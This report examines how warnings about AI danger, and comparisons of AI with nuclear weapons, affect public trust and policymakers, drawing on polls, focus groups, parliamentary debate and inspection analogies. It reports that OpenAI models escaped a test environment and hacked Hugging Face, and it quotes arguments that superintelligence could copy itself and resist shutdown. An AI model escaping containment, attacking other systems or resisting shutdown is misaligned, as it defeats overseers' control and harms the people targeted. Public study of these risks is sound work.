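| Expert who gains from alarm | 80% | 60% | 13% |
| Expert who loses from alarm | 60% | 5% | 57% |
| Someone who can't judge the danger | 50% | 50% | 10% |

Listeners learn little from the warning of an expert who gains from alarm, even if they don't think the expert is lying, because they would expect the same warning whether or not the danger was real. They are most persuaded by an expert who stands to lose something by giving the warning, because few people would accept that loss for a danger they didn't believe in.

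### Whose interest a warning serves

Persuasion research suggests that people believe a speaker more when the message goes against the speaker's interest. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* cites a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and colleagues, in which people read a criminal's views on law enforcement. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for leniency, but he was about as persuasive as a respected official when he argued for stronger enforcement.

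An executive who calls AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons may be arguing partly against their own interests, like the criminal arguing for tougher courts, and partly for them. Frightening people hurts sales and encourages voters to demand regulation. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) reports that several heads of AI companies privately feared a movement to ban the technology. But the article also explains how such warnings could help them. If AI is immensely powerful and dangerous, perhaps only a few companies can build it safely, and investors will want to own those companies. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, told a panel that the warnings were partly fundraising and partly ego. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, said some executives describe them as genuine concern.

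Readers of the 1966 interview could see what a criminal would gain from lenient courts. Listeners disagree about what an AI executive gains from warning about AI, so the same warning can seem like a damaging admission to some and promotion to others. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons is especially easy to take as promotion, because it implies that the product is powerful as well as dangerous. A report of a failed safety test would be harder to take that way.

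### The charge of regulatory capture

In 2026, the argument over motives was mostly about regulation. Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to restrain an industry end up serving its leading firms. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". Sacks repeated the charge throughout 2026. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI,'*, explains that the alleged strategy was to use people's fear to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet, and so get rid of start-ups and open-source rivals.

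According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the largest companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts they would need to get their models certified, and start-ups don't. If certification cost $5 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.01% of its revenue, which was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026. A start-up with $10 million in annual revenue would pay half of it.

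Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, bases his case for rules on competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that commercial incentives can drive companies into a race to the bottom, and that companies must slow their progress so that work on preventing risks can keep up. A company that slows down alone risks losing its place to one that doesn't, which is a reason for a law that binds them all. In August, he responded to concerns about regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or spending on training falls below a threshold.

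On 30 November, Amodei suggested that Congress require independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He also wanted the government to be able to block training or releases. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders called on the same day for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Sacks answered that big laboratories can afford such fixed costs, but the many companies adapting small models can't.

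Sacks's objection fits some of these proposals better than others. An audit can cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, unless the law exempts small companies. The 60-to-90-day wait would mostly hold back companies at the frontier, including Anthropic. But a rule that slows every leading company equally helps whoever is ahead when it starts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown.

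Speakers can ease doubts about their sincerity by giving something up. In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Anthropic has since delayed the first large stage of training its next model by six weeks. The delay is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, although Anthropic chose its length and listeners have little idea how much the company gave up.

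A speaker's sincerity also doesn't settle who should be in charge. Karpf thinks people should take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough" to stop entrusting him with so much power. And a rule can be good for the public even if it benefits the company asking for it. Kahn compares AI with restaurants, where large chains probably find it easier to follow food safety rules, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules.

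### How far the public trusts AI company leaders

Most Americans don't trust the people giving these warnings. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Another 21% had some trust, and 3% had a lot. The question didn't separate competence from honesty, so some of the 74% may think these leaders are competent but dishonest. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports on a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup, in which 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

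Distrust hasn't made people calm about AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% of Americans must both have that concern and distrust the companies' leaders. Some may have worked out the danger for themselves, or heard about it from people they do trust. Others may be worried because they distrust the companies. Amodei has rejected the idea that warnings like his turned the public against AI. He blames "a crisis of trust" that he thinks only real benefits, such as cures for cancer, will end.

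Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) collected spoken answers from 1,087 US adults between 23 March and 3 April. Respondents heard that Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, had called the danger of AI "much greater than the danger of nuclear warheads, by a lot". Many took the warning seriously, but a majority didn't trust Musk to manage the risks. Several brought up the contradiction between warning about AI and building it. A sizable minority thought his intelligence and track record made him better placed than most to manage the risks.

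This fits Karpf's position that someone can believe a warning without trusting the person who gives it. But the survey asked about managing the risk, not whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear warheads. It also had no group that heard the warning from someone else or without the comparison. Respondents had just answered a question about Grok, xAI's chatbot, creating at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, which probably lowered their trust in Musk.

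### Replacing the speakers with an incident

In the summer of 2026, the opinion research firm Engagious tested messages that used company leaders' warnings to persuade people, and then messages without them. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers focus groups held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. The main script argued for safety rules, moving from present problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, to future catastrophe and then to regulation.

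People in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, but they were harder to convince that a catastrophe was plausible. The script included the argument that they should worry because Musk, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had warned about the technology their own companies provide. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. This suggests that a warning against the speaker's own interest does not automatically persuade people.

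Between the two rounds, the full story emerged of how OpenAI's models had broken out of a controlled test environment in July and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Engagious removed the three executives from the script and described the incident in simple terms. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed real, and Engagious describes the persuasive effect as sizable. Participants still mentioned films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*, but they now had a real example too.

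One explanation is that an incident doesn't depend on anyone's honesty the way a forecast does. OpenAI had little to gain from its models attacking another company, and Kahn reports that it paused parts of its training for two weeks afterwards. People who think executives exaggerate the power of their products have less reason to dismiss an event that embarrassed one of those executives.

The focus groups can't confirm this explanation. They were small, and Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the scripts, so the July and August groups may have differed in ways unrelated to the script. At the same time, the firm replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants didn't think applied to them, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The August script also admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction. Raising an objection first had helped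 speakers in the asbestos trials, so that admission could account for some of the improvement. No group heard a script with both the executives and the incident, or with neither, so the groups can't show whether adding the incident mattered more than removing the executives.

Engagious was also developing a message in favour of safety rules, and it judged the rival script, which was optimistic about technology, to be full of weak arguments. A firm that writes both sides of a debate may write one side better. The results alone can't show that company leaders make poor messengers, but they are a good reason to run a randomised experiment with and without the executives, and with and without the incident.

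Distrust of company leaders doesn't automatically lead people to trust the officials who would supervise them. In August, conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation but preferred specific measures to the idea of "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that government would enforce the rules competently, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators.

### Hazard and outrage

Peter Sandman, who co-wrote the manual for chemical plant managers, explains why trust affects how large a risk seems by splitting risk into hazard and outrage. Hazard is what a technical analyst measures, the severity of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Outrage covers everything else that upsets people about a risk, such as being unable to trust the authorities, having no share of control over the danger or being treated unfairly.

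Sandman and his colleagues tested how officials' behavior affects perceived risk by giving people invented news stories about the same kind of hazard in which officials behaved either well or badly. The difference in outrage between the stories changed perceived risk more than a 10,000-fold difference in the seriousness of the hazard did. Adding technical information to the stories had no effect on perceived risk.

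Outrage harms some speakers' credibility more than others'. In the later experiment on radon and nuclear waste, homeowners in the nuclear waste story distrusted the state's spokesman much more than those in the radon story did (about 3.1 versus 2.3 on a five-point scale). Distrust of the independent university scientist who tested their homes was nearly the same in both stories (2.3 and 2.2). If people react to AI in the same way, anger at the companies needn't damage the credibility of a professor who has no stake in them.

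Outrage should hurt a company more when it reassures people than when it warns them. Angry listeners are less likely to believe a distrusted executive who says that AI is safe. If the same executive says that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons but keeps building it, listeners have a new reason to be angry, and may become more worried about AI and less trusting of the executive. Responses to Musk's warning seem to fit this prediction, but nobody has tested it.

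### False alarms and exaggeration

Speakers can also lose credibility later, if the disaster they warned about doesn't happen. Most research on this concerns the weather. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used data from 1986 to 2004 to compare parts of the United States by their false alarm rate, the proportion of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where the rate was higher, after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in the rate went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. The study is observational, so something else about those places might explain part of the difference.

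In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer that gave some groups more false alarms than others. There was some evidence that people ignored the advice more when it was often wrong, but slightly reducing the false alarms made little difference. Telling people the probability of freezing improved their decisions more.

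People sometimes forgive false alarms. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) reports a survey of Carolina coast residents after two hurricanes in 1996 had led to repeated evacuation orders. It found that earlier false alarms had little effect on whether people left. Residents may have understood that a hurricane can change course and that leaving was still sensible.

An accurate warning can also fail to persuade people if it is too bleak. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) gave students an article about global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Students who believed strongly that the world is fair became more sceptical about global warming after reading the bleak version. Neither article was a false alarm, so this is evidence about the effect of tone.

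None of these studies concerns AI, and weather warnings are a poor model for AI warnings because people learn within hours whether a tornado has come and get many warnings to learn from. A warning of extinction that gives no date can never turn out to be a false alarm, but the public can check dated forecasts. Slingshot's respondents heard one from an AI executive, who had said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. If that forecast proves badly wrong, people may also discount the same executive's warnings about catastrophe, although the two have little to do with each other.

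Warnings about AI are meant to help prevent a disaster, whereas a tornado forecast can't stop the tornado. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of an AI disaster isn't fixed, because it depends on what companies and governments do. If they act on a warning and nothing goes wrong, the public can't easily tell whether the precautions worked or the warning was exaggerated. Speakers can protect their credibility a little by giving odds and saying what would lower them. Ten years without a disaster would embarrass someone who had called it certain much more than someone who had put the chance at 10%.

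## How policymakers respond to such comparisons

Most of the people in these experiments can do little about AI beyond voting. Legislators, ministers and their advisers can write rules for it, but there is hardly any direct evidence of how they react to risk comparisons. Nobody seems to have tested whether adding a nuclear comparison to an AI warning changes how officials respond. The indirect evidence consists of surveys of officials' general views on AI, a campaigner's account of private briefings, records of what politicians have said in public, and experiments on how officials respond to opinion polls about other subjects.

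### What officials think of AI

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, with most of the change among Republicans, who went from 43% to 68%. The share who expected AI's overall impact by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

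In a survey of officials, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 24% answered "don't know" when asked how it would affect the chance of a war between great powers. The survey didn't ask about comparisons, and its figures are too old to show what officials think now. But officials who feel this poorly informed, like most of the public, can't check for themselves a claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. British MPs were no more confident. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that only 23% felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society.

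More recent surveys cover the staff who draft American laws. HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* reports that 86% of the aides who responded, including 77% of Republican aides, wanted government rather than private industry to be the first to regulate AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% wanted a mix of federal and state rules. Both questions were about who should regulate AI, so the answers don't show how dangerous aides think it is compared with other technologies.

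Policymakers may also want rules without expecting them to pass. In an older Punchbowl News survey of senior staff, 13% thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation that year, the same share as for a marijuana banking law.

Some members of Congress do worry about catastrophe. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House subcommittee meeting in April 2026 at which Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the invited experts whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Many members were anxious about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected customers because of its apparent ability to hack major institutions. A specific event had made the danger easier to believe, as the Hugging Face attack had for the focus groups that heard about it.

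### Private briefings

The closest thing to direct evidence is García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She works for ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Between late 2024 and May 2025 she briefed more than 70 members of the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures. She estimates that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, and one staff member told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes.

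García Martínez contrasts two ways of opening a meeting with a politician. If she says that AI poses an extinction risk, the politician asks how, and she has to prove it without much authority of her own. If she quotes the 2023 statement in full, including its mention of pandemics and nuclear war, and hands over the list of signatories, the politician reads the names and takes the subject more seriously. Some politicians remark that even Bill Gates signed.

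She credits the names for this, and nothing in her account suggests that the comparison mattered. But the second opening added the names and the comparison together, so their effects can't be separated. Politicians rarely tell a visitor that her argument is stupid, so she had good reason to count their actions instead of relying on what they told her. One in three agreed to support the campaign publicly.

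Some politicians objected that company heads were exaggerating AI's power in order to attract investment. García Martínez calls this a fair concern, but points to people with less to gain, such as Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and employees who were willing to give up company shares worth millions.

According to lgonza's forum post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, the campaign had 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. The post puts the success rate at about 48.5% among politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting. The politicians who agreed to meet were probably more open to the subject than those who didn't. The post's writers declare a conflict of interest because their group works with ControlAI.

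The text these politicians signed cites the 2023 statement but stops at "global priority", leaving out the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. It is close to the shorter version that researchers have not yet tested on the public. The 125 signatures show that legislators will endorse a warning of extinction without the comparison, but not whether fewer would have signed if it had been included.

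### A comparison as a model for rules

A comparison can change how dangerous poll respondents say AI is. It can also give legislators a policy to consider, because they can copy rules that already exist. García Martínez compares AI to bridges, medicines and aircraft. She argues that high-risk industries must show their products are safe before the public uses them, and that AI is a comparable industry and should meet the same standard. An opponent has to argue either that the existing standards are too strict or that AI is different. In her experience, however, a short meeting can turn into a discussion of bridges instead of AI.

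Policymakers draw conflicting lessons from comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the analogy throughout government rhetoric. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to race for advanced AI. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. Others use the same analogy to argue for restraint, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. An official who accepts that AI resembles nuclear weapons may therefore want either to ban it or to build it first.

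Gibbons also uses the analogy to argue that no single executive should decide whether to release a powerful AI model. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. The head of an AI company can similarly decide almost alone to release a model that others may misuse on a large scale. But nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release, in which a company makes a model available to everyone and the harm comes later, from what users do with it.

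The model of inspection depends heavily on the physical properties of nuclear material. Inspectors keep accounts of it:

missing material = opening stock + material received − material shipped − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg, ships 80 kg and has 512 kg at the end. Then 8 kg is unaccounted for, which is roughly the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. Some of that may be measurement error, but the inspectors know to investigate.

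The same accounts would fail for a trained AI model, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so the opening and closing stocks would still match. Inspectors could, however, count the chips used to train large models, and the data centres that house them use a great deal of electricity. Nuclear-style inspection therefore suits the training of AI better than it suits the spread of existing models.

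### The House of Lords, January 2026

In a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the British government about an international moratorium on superintelligence. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, he thanked ControlAI for its support and answered sceptics by saying that nations had agreed a landmark nuclear treaty during the Cold War and that over 98% of nations had since ratified the convention banning chemical weapons. Hunt probably meant the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the United States left in 2019.

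Lord Markham, a Conservative, argued the opposite by comparing superintelligence with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are hard to build, he said, because they require enriched uranium, huge infrastructure and the resources of a state, and other countries can see the work going on. North Korea got them anyway. He thought superintelligence would need far fewer resources and be much easier to hide, so a moratorium that only the West observed would let North Korea or al-Qaeda build it first.

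Part of this argument does not apply to Hunt's proposal, which was for an international agreement, not a one-sided halt. The point about hiding applies to both, though it is weaker while the most capable models need very large data centres and would be stronger if training became cheap.

Supporters of a ban reply that nobody would want to cheat. Hunt told the Lords that no country has an interest in losing control of its own military systems. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, develops the argument in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He used to think nuclear war was the most dangerous threat facing humanity, and now considers superintelligence a threat "analogous in scale". He writes that a nuclear weapon is an instrument, whereas a superintelligent system could improve and copy itself and resist being shut down. If nobody could control it, no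 state would gain by building it first.

Markham, by contrast, expects whoever builds superintelligence first to take everything, which assumes that the winner can control it. He and Browne disagree more about whether anyone could control AI than about how it compares with nuclear weapons. Even if Browne is right, a government that wrongly expects to keep control would still be tempted to cheat, so a treaty would need a way to detect violations.

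Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators would continue to oversee most AI systems where people use them. She said that the AI Security Institute, a state body, tested the most advanced models and that Britain worked with other countries.

Four other speakers, including Markham, accepted that the danger was serious but doubted that a moratorium would work. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, entirely agreed with Hunt that there was real danger ahead, but thought the United States would block any agreement while Donald Trump was president. Campaigners who convince policymakers that a risk is large may therefore make little progress on policy, because policymakers can still doubt that the proposed measure is feasible.

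Politicians can also draw opposite conclusions from the same difference between the technologies. UK Defence Journal's *Autonomous weapons an 'Oppenheimer moment', peer warns* reports a peer's warning that weapons that choose their own targets may matter as much as the arrival of nuclear weapons did. She added that they are comparatively cheap and accessible, which makes them easier to spread and misuse. Markham saw the ease of building AI as a reason to doubt that a ban could work, whereas the peer found these weapons more worrying because they are cheap.

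### The UN candidate and the head of the nuclear agency

Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga for UN secretary-general, called in September 2026 for AI rules like those for nuclear weapons. In an interview with the news agency AFP, reported in Lithuanian in Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she said the world was close to a third world war in which AI would be a threat alongside nuclear weapons. She said humanity's priorities should be to give up nuclear weapons and regulate AI, beginning with an agreement between the United States and China.

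In an interview with the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), IAEA head Rafael Grossi rejected the idea of governing AI globally. He said that algorithms are so complex that it is almost impossible to grasp what is happening in Russia, China and the United States, and asked how anyone could pretend to manage all of that together. He preferred a few common criteria and minimum guarantees agreed with the leading companies, much as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's nuclear corporation.

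Grossi's view deserves some weight because he knows what nuclear inspections require, but he borrowed from the nuclear model himself. Rosatom belongs to the Russian state, but most leading AI companies are private, so a promise from one of them would not bind its government or its competitors. A-Baki's proposal partly avoids his objection, since a deal between two governments needn't cover every algorithm. She didn't explain how either government would check that the other was complying.

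National rules do not require checks on foreign governments. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, nuclear policy specialists LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than creating an international framework, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons. Some legislators are pursuing national rules. In March 2026, British MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, lgonza reports. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

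### Reaching officials through voters

A comparison could also influence officials it doesn't persuade, if it changes what voters want and officials follow voters. Political scientists have tested whether officials follow voters on the use of nuclear weapons. Between October 2024 and January 2025 they surveyed 103 members of the British Parliament and 406 British and 420 American government employees in policy roles. Participants imagined advising their president or prime minister after Iran had killed thousands of troops and civilians with chemical weapons. Some read that 81% of the public would support nuclear retaliation, and others that 81% would oppose it.

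| Who answered | Would probably advise a nuclear strike: public opposed | Public in favour | Thought their leader would probably prefer one: public opposed | Public in favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British parliamentarians | 19% | 35% | 23% | 36% |
| British government employees | 26% | 42% | 37% | 59% |
| American government employees | 34% | 57% | 48% | 67% |

The poll moved all three groups in the same direction. The difference in advice among parliamentarians was about eight people and narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was as large as the difference among British government employees. Earlier experiments on military action found similar gaps, of 15 to 19 percentage points, among Israeli legislators, British parliamentarians and American officers.

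The effect was weaker when North Korea had already used nuclear weapons. In that case, public support raised the share who would advise a nuclear strike by only 9 to 11 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in just one of the three groups. Officials may pay less attention to voters when they think strategy leaves them little choice. The same might be true of a government that believes it is in an AI race.

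This experiment tests whether public opinion influences officials, so it can't show whether comparisons influence the public. None of the participants read about AI. The scenarios were imaginary, and the government employees came from Prolific, so few are likely to have advised a president.

By a rough calculation, the indirect effect could be small. Public support differed by at least 62 points between the two versions of the poll (81% versus at most 19%), which changed parliamentarians' advice by 16 points, or about a quarter of a point for each point of public support. If the relationship were linear and the same for AI, a comparison that raised public support for a rule by 5 points would win over about 1.3% of parliamentarians, or about eight of the 650 MPs in the House of Commons.

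The public already favours AI rules by a wide margin, so a comparison can add less support. In the AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, 81% of voters in states with competitive Senate races wanted guardrails on AI and 6% wanted no regulation. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave 1,202 Americans arguments for and against a treaty banning weapons that fire without human control, enforced by an international agency. The proposal is close to the nuclear model, and 74% favoured it even though the US government opposed such a ban.

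Officials who see these polls are already in a position similar to that of the experiment's high-support group, but most have not acted on the polls. One likely reason is that AI is a low priority for voters, a factor the experiment didn't vary.

Voters also compete with companies for officials' attention. lgonza counts at least 530 meetings on AI in government disclosures between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025. In the department responsible for AI, industry outnumbered everyone else in such meetings by almost nine to one. García Martínez brings polls to her own meetings, including a poll in which 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. She finds that some politicians care about the polls much more than others do.
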